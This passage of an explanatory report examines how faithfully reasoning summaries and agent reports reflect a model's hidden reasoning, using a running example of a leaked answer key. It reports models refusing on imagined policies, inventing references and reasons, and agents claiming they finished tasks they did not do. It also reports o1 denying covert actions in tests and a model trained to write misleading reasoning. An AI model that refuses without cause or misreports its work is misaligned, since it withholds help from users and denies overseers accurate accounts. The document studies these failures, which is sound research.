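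References are a problem because they can point to something much earlier in the trace. A trace might contain the sentence "That can't be right, so go back to the earlier case" several thousand words after that case. Adding the sentences on either side to the premise doesn't help, since neither the rejected result nor the earlier case is nearby. If a branch was abandoned, a method such as INFUSE, which already favours sentences that support a claim, would be even less likely to find the rejection. An LLM judge can read the whole trace at once, so it doesn't need to select sentences, but it may still overlook one short remark among thousands.

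### A dataset that could validate the scores

To test whether entailment scores work for reasoning summaries, researchers need pairs of traces and summaries with reliable labels. The traces should come from open-weight models, whose full reasoning is available. They should cover maths, code and ordinary decisions, and include wrong answers, abandoned attempts and cases where the model used a leaked answer or another shortcut.

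One hundred traces could be enough for a first study. Each would be paired with a careful summary, like notebook summary A, and with five edited versions of that summary. Each edited version would have one fault: it is too vague, presents a rejected result as the answer, invents a reason, overgeneralises, or omits a step that matters. The resulting 600 pairs would include 100 examples of each fault, enough to estimate how often a measure catches that fault to within about ten percentage points. The study should also include some unedited summaries by several models, because ROSCOE's results show that success on planted errors may not carry over to real ones.

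Annotators would need to judge whether the trace supports each sentence of the summary as a report of what the model wrote and concluded. They would also need to mark which steps of the trace a reader with a stated purpose, such as deciding whether to trust the model with invoices, needs to know about. They should mark the steps before they see any summary, so that a well-written one doesn't persuade them that its omissions are unimportant.

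The annotation time is manageable. A trace of 4,000 tokens has about 3,000 words and takes around 13 minutes to read. If three people judge each pair, each person judges two summaries per trace, and each summary takes another three minutes, the 600 pairs would take about 285 hours. Traces of 20,000 tokens would take several times as long, and the annotators would make more mistakes, so a study might need a separate, smaller set of long traces.

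With such a dataset, researchers could compare entailment scores with LLM judges and with the simple controls for copying and length. They should set the pass threshold on one kind of trace, such as maths, and test it on another, because ROSCOE's thresholds didn't carry over between datasets.

The same pairs would allow a test of coverage that needs no entailment model. A second language model would receive the problem and the summary and try to write out the steps of the original trace. It would also try without the summary, because a capable model can solve many problems unaided. The summary would get credit only for steps that the second model recovers with it and not without it. In the notebook case, the second model would probably work out 72 and 64.80 on its own, so F would get little credit for mentioning them. If the second model couldn't see the note in the original prompt, it would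 be unlikely to guess that the first model had relied on an answer key, so only a summary that mentioned the note would get credit for step 5.

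## What deployed systems show their users

If the customer with the 24 notebooks asked a hosted Claude, GPT or Gemini model for the price, they would get an answer and perhaps a short summary of how the model reached it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all withhold the trace itself, so the customer could not score the summary with an entailment measure. They would have the summary to use as the hypothesis, but no trace to use as the premise.

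### What the three companies return

As of November 2026, Anthropic gives developers three display settings for a Claude model's reasoning. One returns a summary, one returns an empty field, and one, still in beta, returns only the short progress notes that some models write between actions. No setting returns the raw trace. Many models, including all of the Claude 5 series, leave the field empty by default, so users of a product built on them see no summary unless its developer requests one.

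Anthropic says the summary "preserves the key ideas" of the reasoning, though which ideas are key depends on the reader's purpose. A different model writes the summary. The model that did the reasoning never sees the summary, so it can't correct mistakes there. The reader may also be unsure what the text summarises, because some Claude models return shortened progress notes in the same form as summaries of reasoning when summaries are switched on. The model writes those notes for the person watching, so they may present its work differently from the reasoning trace.

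Google's *Gemini thinking*, a developer guide from June 2026, describes two kinds of summary, both available only on request. One is a single text at the end, and the other arrives in pieces while the model is still reasoning. The second kind seems more prone to error. In the notebook trace, a summariser given only steps 1 to 3 has no information that the model will later drop the 70.80 from step 3, so it might send "The price is 70.80" and be unable to retract it.

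OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, also from June 2026, has similar rules. Developers must request a summary, and for the newest models they may first have to verify their organisation. The guide includes a sample summary for the question "What is the capital of France?" The model's answer is six words long, and the summary is about 75. The summary, written in the first person, mentions that Paris is known for its history, art and culture and that "it might be nice to add just a hint of that charm". The model's reasoning may have included this, or the summariser may have padded a trace that contained little more than "Paris". The user can't check which happened without seeing the trace.

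Users who request a summary of a model's reasoning don't always get one. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 predict rulings of the European Court of Human Rights. With a plain prompt, the summary was empty in 50% of cases, although the model used about 1,700 reasoning tokens on average. It was empty in 20% of cases with an expert's step-by-step instructions and 7% with instructions derived from the court's own guide. These percentages are rough, since they would fit 15, 6 and 2 of the study's 30 cases. Raina and colleagues did not grade the summaries because they thought they might be unfaithful, though they did not test this.

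Google's *Gemini の思考*, a newer guide in Japanese, also tells developers to expect some empty or missing summaries. An empty summary passes every forward test, so a developer who scores summaries automatically should count the empty ones separately.

All three companies charge for the full reasoning, and OpenAI and Google report how many tokens it took. A user who receives a 100-token summary of 5,000 tokens of reasoning can work out that the summary is 2% as long, but not what it leaves out. Anthropic sends an encrypted copy of the full reasoning with each response, which the developer returns with the next message so that the model can continue from it. The developer therefore has the premise needed for an entailment check but can't read it. In principle, the developer could send the copy back and ask Anthropic to check a disputed summary against it.

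### Who can run the check

The provider can compare a summary with the trace because it has both, and an outside auditor can do so if the provider grants access. Anyone can do it with open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, because they return their full reasoning to whoever runs them. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to work with these traces and states that the company's hosted models will not offer raw reasoning "for the time being".

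Researchers can use open-weight models to test whether an entailment measure works on reasoning traces. But they would normally have to supply their own summariser, so they can't use the results to judge how faithful Claude's or Gemini's summaries are.

Users of hosted models can still run weaker checks. They can see whether the summary contradicts the answer. They can also edit the prompt, which tests the trace and the summariser together. Suppose the customer changes the key in the note from 64.80 to 70.80, and over repeated runs the model's answer changes with it. If the summaries never mention the note, they have left out something that affected the answer. But the customer can't tell whether the trace omitted the note or the summariser did.

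Google advises developers who get an unexpected answer to study the summary carefully to see how the model reached its conclusion. This works only if the summary is faithful and includes what the developer needs. A developer who received notebook summary F, which ends before mentioning the answer key, would have no reason to look for a leaked answer.

### What OpenAI tested in 2024

OpenAI (2024) reported a test of its summariser in the system card, or safety report, for its o1 model. The company gave the preview version of o1 its standard prompts for testing whether a model refuses harmful requests. In 0.06% of responses, the summary contained disallowed content but the answer didn't. In a second test, the company found no summaries that improperly reproduced training data.

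Neither test compares the summary with the trace. Summary D, "It settled the reading from the wording and answered 64.80", would pass both, since a false reason for a discount isn't disallowed content. The first test could even reward an unfaithful summary. If a trace contains dangerous instructions that the answer leaves out, a summary that hides them passes where one that repeats them would fail. OpenAI has good reason not to show users such instructions, but an auditor would want to know they were there. A summary could meet both needs by reporting that the model had considered dangerous instructions, without repeating them.

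Researchers compared some commercial summaries with the underlying reasoning and found that the summaries were far shorter and sometimes wrong. Anugraha and colleagues collected human ratings of summaries written as training data, so their ratings can't replace such a comparison.

OpenAI compared traces with answers by prompting GPT-4o to look for deception in 102,443 responses by the preview version of o1. GPT-4o flagged 180 of them. In 91 of these, the model had imagined a policy and withheld something because of it. In one example, a user asked for a study plan, apparently for a Chinese university. In its trace, the model concluded that helping would amount to cheating, but in its answer it refused without giving a reason. In another 43 cases, the model made something up, usually references, and its trace suggested that it knew.

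GPT-4o had been right on 92% of a small set of labelled examples, but one can't tell from this how many of the 102,443 responses it wrongly passed. The method would work just as well on summaries as on answers, and a provider already has the necessary texts.

According to the same system card, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had no access to o1's hidden reasoning traces and relied on short accounts from the model itself. When Apollo confronted o1 about its covert actions, the model denied them or gave a false explanation in 99% of cases. Apollo had designed the scenarios to provoke covert behaviour, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary use, but it does show that a model's own account can't replace access to its trace.

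### Thinking text and answer text

When the summary is switched off, users see only the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, measured how often the answer mentions a misleading hint that appears in the reasoning. The data are nearly the same as in Young's comparison of three classifiers, with 10,506 cases in which one of 12 open-weight models followed a hint to a wrong answer. Young searched the thinking text (the trace) and the answer text separately for words associated with each type of hint. For a hint from a stolen answer key, for example, the words were "unauthorized", "stolen", "leaked" and "confidential".

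| Keyword in thinking text | Keyword in answer text | Cases | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| yes | no | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| no | yes | 48 | 0.5% |
| no | no | 1,236 | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would find a keyword in about 33% of cases, compared with 88% for someone who read the thinking text. Young emphasises that the omissions run almost entirely in one direction, with 55.4% of cases having a keyword only in the thinking text and 0.5% only in the answer. This mostly restates the difference between the two rates, because the gap between 55.4% and 0.5% has to equal the gap between 88% and 33% however the cases overlap. If keywords in the two texts were unrelated, about 59% of cases would have one only in the thinking text, slightly more than Young found.

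Length accounts for some of the gap. A typical trace in the study has more than 4,000 tokens, while many answers are a single letter. The lists also include ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent". If every 100 tokens had a 2% chance of containing one of these words by accident, a trace of 4,300 tokens would have a 58% chance of at least one match, and a one-letter answer would have no chance.

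The keywords can also miss a real acknowledgement. On a question about diabetic patients and catheters, Step-3.5-Flash gave the hinted answer "as indicated by the provided answer key". That sentence contains none of the four keywords for stolen answers, so the search counts it as an omission. Young regards it as a euphemism because it hides the unauthorised access, but a reader would still learn that the answer came from a key. Less seriously, about 6.5% of the responses reached a length limit, which may have cut off an acknowledgement.

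Most importantly, models don't write their answers as summaries of their reasoning. A multiple-choice question asks for a letter, and a model that gives only the letter hasn't misreported its reasoning. This probably explains much of the variation between models in how often keywords appear only in the thinking text, which ranges from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. None of the 819 answers from GPT-OSS-120B, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, contained a keyword. According to Young, bare letters account for most of the omissions in models with high rates. The 55.4% is therefore a rough measure of what readers miss without the trace, not an estimate of how often summaries mislead.

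The answers that give a reason are more informative. Young read more than 60 cases and found some where the reason was invented. On the same catheter question, DeepSeek-R1's thinking text contained an argument for option B, but the hint pointed to D. The model answered D and gave an explanation that was not in its thinking text, which was that diabetes dilutes the urine and leaves fewer minerals to build up on a catheter.

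This real answer has the same fault as notebook summary D. A forward test with the thinking text as premise should catch it, because nothing in that text supports the claim about dilute urine. The same test would pass an answer that said only "D", since the thinking text does reach that answer. Young gives these cases as examples and doesn't report how common they are.

At least one omission looks planned, because GPT-OSS-120B wrote in its thinking text that it would not state that an option was false, "to avoid confusion". Young suspects that training is the main cause of the gap, because it usually rewards only the final answer, but didn't test this.

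### Agents that report work they didn't do

An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task, such as by opening files or searching the web, and it usually finishes with a report to the user. The report is more like a summary than a multiple-choice answer is, because it tells the user what happened. A developer who runs the agent's tools also has a log of how the agent used them. That log can serve as the premise for checking the report's claims about actions, even if the reasons for those actions stay hidden.

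Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, studied reports that claim more than the agent achieved. They count a final report as unfaithful if it claims or strongly implies that the agent completed the task as instructed, but the record of the run does not show that it did.

Suppose an agent is asked to price 24 notebooks from a shop's price list, but it can't open the file and assumes a price of 3 euros each. The summary "According to the price list, the total is 72 euros" would be unfaithful. The summary "I couldn't open the price list, but at 3 euros each the total would be 72" would be faithful, even though the agent hasn't done the task. The definition doesn't cover the opposite error, where an agent finishes the task but doesn't say so.

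Xu and colleagues gave three small open-weight models some tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, for instance because a file was unreadable or a download unavailable, and similar tasks that worked normally. In their dataset, 940 of the 3,210 runs (29%) ended in an unfaithful report. The researchers reran tasks to even out the numbers of faithful and unfaithful reports, so the 29% doesn't show how often the models would normally give unfaithful reports on these tasks.

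A separate test on two of the models shows how much the prompt matters. The table gives the share of unfaithful reports with and without a correction method.

| Prompt | Gemma3-12B | Gemma3-12B, corrected | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urges the agent not to give up | 57.9% | 18.4% | 80.9% | 19.7% |
| Neutral | 57.9% | 19.3% | 73.6% | 16.4% |
| Asks the agent to report failures | 37.7% | 14.0% | 33.1% | 9.8% |

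Asking for honesty reduced unfaithful reports by about a third for Gemma and by more than half for Qwen. The correction method reduced them further. It uses a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, to estimate the probability of an unfaithful report during the run. When the estimate exceeds 0.5, the agent has to review its actions and correct its account.

Xu and colleagues report an average reduction of 40.6%, but this figure is in percentage points. The method removed about 70% of the unfaithful reports. Their comparison doesn't include agents that review their work every time, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the probe rather than the review.

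Xu and colleagues also tested how much an LLM judge improves when given the record. The table gives the average AUC over the three models.

| Checker | Final report only | Last 30% of the record | Full record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The full record helped DeepSeek-V3.2 a little and didn't help GPT-4o-mini. Xu and colleagues suspect that tool errors and abandoned drafts distract the judges, which would also be a problem with long reasoning traces. But the experiment probably understates the value of the record. Judges given the final report without the record could still read the agent's starting files and the files it created, so they had some evidence of what it had done. Both judges are also weaker than today's leading models, which may make better use of a long record.

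The probe did much better, with an average AUC of 0.92, but it had the advantage of training on labelled runs of the same kind. Every unfaithful report in the dataset came from an impossible task, so a probe that only detected task failure would separate those runs from the successful ones. Testing the probe on the impossible tasks alone would show whether it can distinguish a false report from an honest admission of failure.

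Users of hosted models can't run such a probe because it needs the model's activations. They can instead give an LLM judge the final report and the tool log and ask it to check each claim about what the agent did.

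## Experiments that change the reasoning and watch the answer

A tool log independently records what an agent did, but no such record exists of how a model computed an answer. Researchers therefore test reasoning traces by changing the trace or the prompt and checking whether the answer changes. If the answer doesn't depend on the trace's content, a summary can match the trace in every detail and still mislead readers about how the model reached its answer.

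### The tests of 2023

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model in four ways.

| Change to the trace | What it tests |
| --- | --- |
| Cut it off early and ask for the answer | Whether the model had settled on an answer before it finished |
| Put a mistake in one sentence and let the model continue | Whether the answer follows from the trace |
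| Reword the beginning and let the model continue | Whether the exact wording carries hidden information |
| Replace everything with dots | Whether extra computation helps without reasoning in words |

In one question, 30% of a population own a TV and 24% of those people own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. It had followed the altered trace, even though the correct option, 7.2%, was slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% was.

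How much the model depended on its written reasoning varied widely between tasks. The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of simple science questions. Rewording the reasoning had little effect on accuracy, and replacing it with dots gave no better accuracy than answering immediately. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their written reasoning, perhaps because they could answer more questions without it.

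An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model may not have used the trace, or it may have corrected the mistake. The traces in this study averaged only four sentences. Current reasoning models write longer traces, which give them far more opportunity to correct mistakes.

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, changed the input instead. They trained small models to give a label and a short explanation, then looked for inserted words that changed the label. Given a description of a musician in a black suit, one model labelled the statement "A tall person in a suit" as neutral. Inserting "blue" before "suit" in the statement changed the label to contradiction, but the model explained that "A man is not a tall person". On each of three datasets, the worst model's explanations left out the inserted word for 37% to 59% of test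 items.

Their other test builds a new input from the reasons in the explanation and checks whether the model gives the same label. When the task was to pick which of two sentences contradicts common sense, the label changed for 23% to 40% of items. A developer could adapt this test to reasoning summaries by giving the model a summary in place of its trace. Notebook summary C, "It applied the discount to the four notebooks beyond 20, giving 70.80", would probably lead the model to answer 70.80, which would expose an error that most entailment measures miss. But D and F both contain 64.80, so the model could just repeat it.

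### How much one step affects confidence

Lanham and colleagues recorded only whether the answer changed. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure how much less confident the model becomes. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. Their logit difference, LD, is the gap between the best correct token and the best incorrect one, divided by a constant that makes different models comparable. They put an error in one step, delete everything after it and calculate the percentage fall:

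NLDD = 100 × (LD for the clean trace − LD for the corrupted trace) / |LD for the clean trace|

NLDD stands for normalised logit difference decay. If the LD for 64.80 were 4 with the intact notebook trace and 1 with an error in step 5, the NLDD would be 75. A negative value means the error made the model more confident in the correct answer.

Ye and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On school maths problems, the average NLDD was 97 for Llama, 96 for DeepSeek-Coder and 61 for Gemma. On logic puzzles about invented creatures, it was 21 for Llama, 84 for DeepSeek-Coder and −52 for Gemma. Gemma solved 99% of those puzzles, even though its answers didn't depend on its written steps in the expected way. A summary of those steps could still get a perfect score on an entailment measure.

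The paper also reports a "reasoning horizon" at 70% to 85% of the trace, after which steps contribute little. Its detailed results support this only loosely. By its step counts, the most influential step came anywhere from 63% to 100% of the way through, and was the last step in two of nine combinations of model and task. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low score can also mean the earlier steps were already enough. A high score for an early step may come partly from deleting the later ones.

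### Computation that leaves nothing to summarise

Filler didn't help the model that Lanham and colleagues tested, but it does help some newer ones. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (July 2026), Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda asked 13 models to answer sums immediately, with no written reasoning, and then with the numbers 1 to 100 inserted before the answer. The sequence was the same for every question, so it carried no information about any of them. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the models.

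| Model | Multi-step arithmetic | With filler | Four-digit multiplication | With filler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on arithmetic, but the researchers couldn't insert the filler into its output themselves, so selection effects may have inflated that figure.

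The summary "It counted to 100 and gave the product" would describe such a trace completely and accurately. It would pass any forward or coverage test but contain no information about how the model multiplied the numbers.

Filler also helped Opus 4.5 follow a hidden instruction to answer "N/A" whenever the product was odd. The model did this for 33.5% of odd products without filler and 44.5% with it, and was no less accurate on the other products. The tasks are artificial, and the gains are small compared with those from ordinary written reasoning. In one test on an open-weight model, filler helped even when the model couldn't connect it to the question, so the benefit can't come entirely from extra work on the problem.

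Training can make a trace misleading. Baherwani and colleagues rewarded a model for answering correctly while writing reasoning that would lead another model to the wrong answer. The model learned to state the correct answer early, write a word such as "wait", and argue for a wrong answer, but still give the correct one at the end. A summary of such a trace might report that the model changed its answer. A checker that tracked which ideas the trace adopts and rejects would confirm this because it matches the trace, even though the model kept its original answer.

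### Is an omission unfaithful?

Hint experiments, like the one behind Young's comparison of three classifiers, test whether the trace leaves out something that influenced the answer. When a hint in the prompt makes the model switch to the hinted answer, researchers check whether the trace mentions the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, first reproduced the usual result. In three small models, at least 80% of the traces didn't acknowledge the hint. The rate was still high in two larger models, including the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B, though it fell as low as 65% on one dataset.

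There is a strong case for calling these traces unfaithful. The model answered differently without the hint, which is good evidence that the hint affected the answer. A reader who sees only the other reasons will misunderstand why the model answered as it did. Similarly, a judge who gives sound legal reasons for a ruling but conceals that a friend requested it has misled the public, even if those reasons also influenced the decision.

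Zaman and Srivastava, whose paper appeared at the ACL computational linguistics conference in July 2026, reply that this confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model's computation involves so many operations that any account in words has to leave most of them out. A trace can accurately describe part of the process without mentioning the hint.

Some of their evidence comes from other tests of the traces that had failed the hint test. Replacing the whole trace with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 72% for the larger models. They also trained models to forget single reasoning steps. For one small Llama model, this changed the answer in at least half of the traces they could test. These results show that the traces, or the knowledge in them, mattered to the answer, but not that the traces gave the main reason for it.

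Their new measure, faithful@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint. The model produces 128 traces for each question. If n of them switch to the hinted answer and c of those mention the hint, then

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. The result is then averaged over the questions. With a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, one small model came close to 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two stayed below 0.5. With hints in metadata or marked with black squares, the small models' rates hardly rose. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the professor's hint probably shaped the reasoning in every run, and that the model only sometimes put it into words.

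The rise is weak evidence for this, because faithful@k has to rise with k whenever some traces mention the hint and others don't. If 4 of 40 traces mention it, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is 0.88. A nearly flat curve may only mean that very few traces mention the hint. For someone who reads a single trace, faithful@1 is the relevant measure.

Their best evidence comes from testing whether the hint acts through the trace. They took traces that were written with a hint in the prompt but never mentioned it, and attached them to the same prompt without the hint. If the model then became more likely to give the hinted answer, some of the hint's influence must have passed through the trace. With the professor's hint, they found a significant effect for all three small models on all three datasets. For Qwen-3-32B they found it on one of two datasets, and with metadata hints the effect was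 negative.

So a trace can cause the answer and still omit a hint that shaped the reasoning. Suppose the notebook trace had no step 5, and step 4 was instead a claim that the wording favours a discount on the whole order. The model might then answer 64.80 even after someone deleted the note from the prompt. But if the note had led the model to read the wording that way, a reader couldn't tell from the trace.

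In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the trace to scratch paper and argues that it is most informative when the model needs it to work something out. A hint that states the answer requires no working, so the model has little reason to write about it.

To test this, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B clues of varying difficulty. The model had failed each maths problem in all ten earlier attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. One clue was a fake record of a code change, which gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning. Only three of those traces plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed how the model worked it out. OpenAI's o3, used as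 a detector without access to the clue, recognised 99.3% of the runs that used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others.

This standard is lenient, since a trace that shows the working passes even if it gives a false source for the numbers. When the researchers required the trace to acknowledge the clue, the models were unreliable even on complex clues. The researchers also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which they note may have led to more mentions than normal.

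The note in the notebook example states the answer outright, so METR's result for complex clues doesn't cover it. The detector caught about 99% of runs with equally simple clues, but those problems were too hard for the model, and the detector may have caught the runs because the derivation was missing. The notebook price is easy to derive on either reading, so a trace without step 5 could look complete.

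### Steps that only the summary leaves out

The incompleteness defence depends on computations being hard to put into words. Step 5 is easy for a summariser to include, because the trace already contains it as a short sentence. The need to save space only justifies dropping steps that made little difference to the answer. The customer sees only one summary, so it doesn't help that another summary of the same trace might have mentioned the note.

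METR's defence could apply to some summaries, and a developer can test whether it does by running the same detector on the traces and then on their summaries. If the detector caught 99% of clue use in the traces but only 60% in the summaries, the summariser would be removing the evidence that makes an incomplete trace useful. Such a detector would find almost no evidence in Summary F, "It found 72, then 64.80 with the discount on the whole order".

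How serious it is to omit step 5 also depends on whether the note affected the answer, which only an experiment can show.

### Weighting coverage by effect

Coverage, the share of the trace's steps that a summary supports, needs a rule for which steps matter. Interventions can provide one:

1. Cut the trace off just before a step, and have the model continue without that step 100 times.
2. Cut it off just after the same step, and have the model continue another 100 times.
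3. Compare how often the model gives its original answer. The size of the difference is the step's effect, eᵢ.
4. Repeat for every step and use the effects as weights.

In the formula for weighted coverage, eᵢ then replaces wᵢ:

causal coverage = Σ eᵢcᵢ / Σ eᵢ

The developer has to remove the later steps because step 6 states the answer, 64.80. If step 6 stayed in, the model could copy the answer from it, and no earlier step would seem to matter. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, solve the same problem by removing steps that reveal the answer. To test step 5, the developer also has to delete the note from the prompt, or the model may find the note again.

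The effects below are invented. With each step left in, the model answers 64.80 in all 100 runs.

| Step removed | Runs answering 64.80 | Effect | Covered by F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. 24 × 3 = 72 | 99 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2. Discount on the whole order gives 64.80 | 96 | 0.04 | yes |
| 3. Discount beyond 20 gives 70.80 | 98 | 0.02 | no |
| 4. The wording does not settle it | 98 | 0.02 | no |
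| 5. The key has 64.80 | 50 | 0.50 | no |
| 6. Take the first reading, answer 64.80 | 99 | 0.01 | no |

Without the note, nothing favors either reading, and the model picks each one half the time. The effects add up to 0.60, of which F covers 0.05, so F scores 8%. It would score 33% if every step counted equally. A summary that omits only step 5 scores 17%, while one that omits only step 1 scores 98%. This scoring doesn't require anyone to decide in advance that the note is important. The forward test is still necessary, because a summary could mention the note and also invent a second reason.

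### What it costs

In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on 20 traces of maths reasoning, with 100 continuations for each sentence. The traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so a trace of average length needs about 14,400 continuations. If each continuation is half as long as the trace on average, they total roughly 30 million tokens. A trace ten times as long would need about a hundred times as many tokens, since it would have about ten times as many sentences to test and each continuation would be about ten times as long.

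A developer could run fewer tests by testing only the steps that a summary omits. They could also remove several of those steps from the reasoning at once, and test them one by one only if the answer changes.

Nikankin and colleagues found that asking an LLM judge which steps matter works poorly, though it would take much less computation than running experiments. They looked for the smallest set of steps that still led a model to the correct answer. On average, this set contained 18% to 31% of the steps that came before the model had what it needed to answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the text, could tell necessary steps from removable ones at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations was right at least 80% of the time, though the labels came from a method that also used the model's internals, which may have favoured the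 classifier. Even so, an LLM's judgement of which steps matter seems a poor substitute for an experiment, at least in maths.

### When the weights mislead

Random variation is a serious problem in long traces. With 100 runs per step, a step that does nothing can easily seem to have an effect of 0.01. In a trace of 1,000 such steps, these false effects would add up to 10, and a real effect of 0.50 would have only about 5% of the total weight. A summary could omit the decisive step and lose few points. Developers would need to treat effects that could be due to chance as zero.

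Redundancy can make an important step look unimportant. If the developer removes step 5 but leaves the note in the prompt, the model may write the step again, so removing it will seem to have little effect. *Thought Anchors* partly deals with this by comparing only runs in which the replacement sentence has a different meaning, but the original idea can still return later. *Thought Branches* (2025) therefore uses only runs in which the removed idea never returns.

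That stricter rule would distort the notebook scores in another way. A model that never calculates 64.80 can't give it as the answer, so the effect of step 2 would rise to 1.00. With the other effects unchanged, F's score would rise from 8% to 65%. The stricter rule identifies what the answer required. But an auditor wants to know why the model chose 64.80 over 70.80, so a sum the model could easily redo should have little weight.

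Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, account for redundancy by testing each step in two contexts. They slightly change the numbers in a step, once with the earlier steps intact and once with errors in those steps too, and average the two effects on the model's confidence. A step that repeats an earlier result may make no difference when the earlier steps are intact, but may preserve the answer when they contain errors. By this measure, about 35% of the steps that Kimi-K2.6, a large open-weight model, wrote on competition maths had almost no effect. The method suits arithmetic but can't be applied to step 4 of the notebook trace, which contains no numbers.

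The choice of method also affects which steps seem important. When Bogdan and colleagues made the model answer immediately after each sentence, calculations had the largest effects, but plans and changes of direction mattered more when they let it finish its reasoning. This is probably because a plan determines which calculations follow.

Human labels can't easily settle which method is best. *FaithCoT-Bench* compared several tests with experts' judgements of which traces were unfaithful. On algebra problems, F1 scores ranged across models from 40% to 67% for inserting mistakes, 15% to 46% for removing steps, and 42% to 73% for an LLM judge. According to the paper, interventions fail when they change steps that don't matter. But the experts, like the LLM judge, relied on signs in the text, so agreement with them doesn't prove that a test is closer to the model's computation.

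A step can also have little effect on the answer and still be essential to the reader. Without step 3, the model might never notice the second reading and would still answer 64.80, so the step's weight is only 0.02. But a reader who doesn't know about the second reading can't understand why the note mattered. A developer could give such steps a minimum weight, based on what readers with a stated purpose say they need.

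Causal coverage gives no weight to an influence that the trace never mentions. If the model had relied on the note without writing step 5, the remaining effects would total 0.10 and F would score 50%. To detect that influence, the developer would have to edit the note in the prompt and see whether the answer changed.
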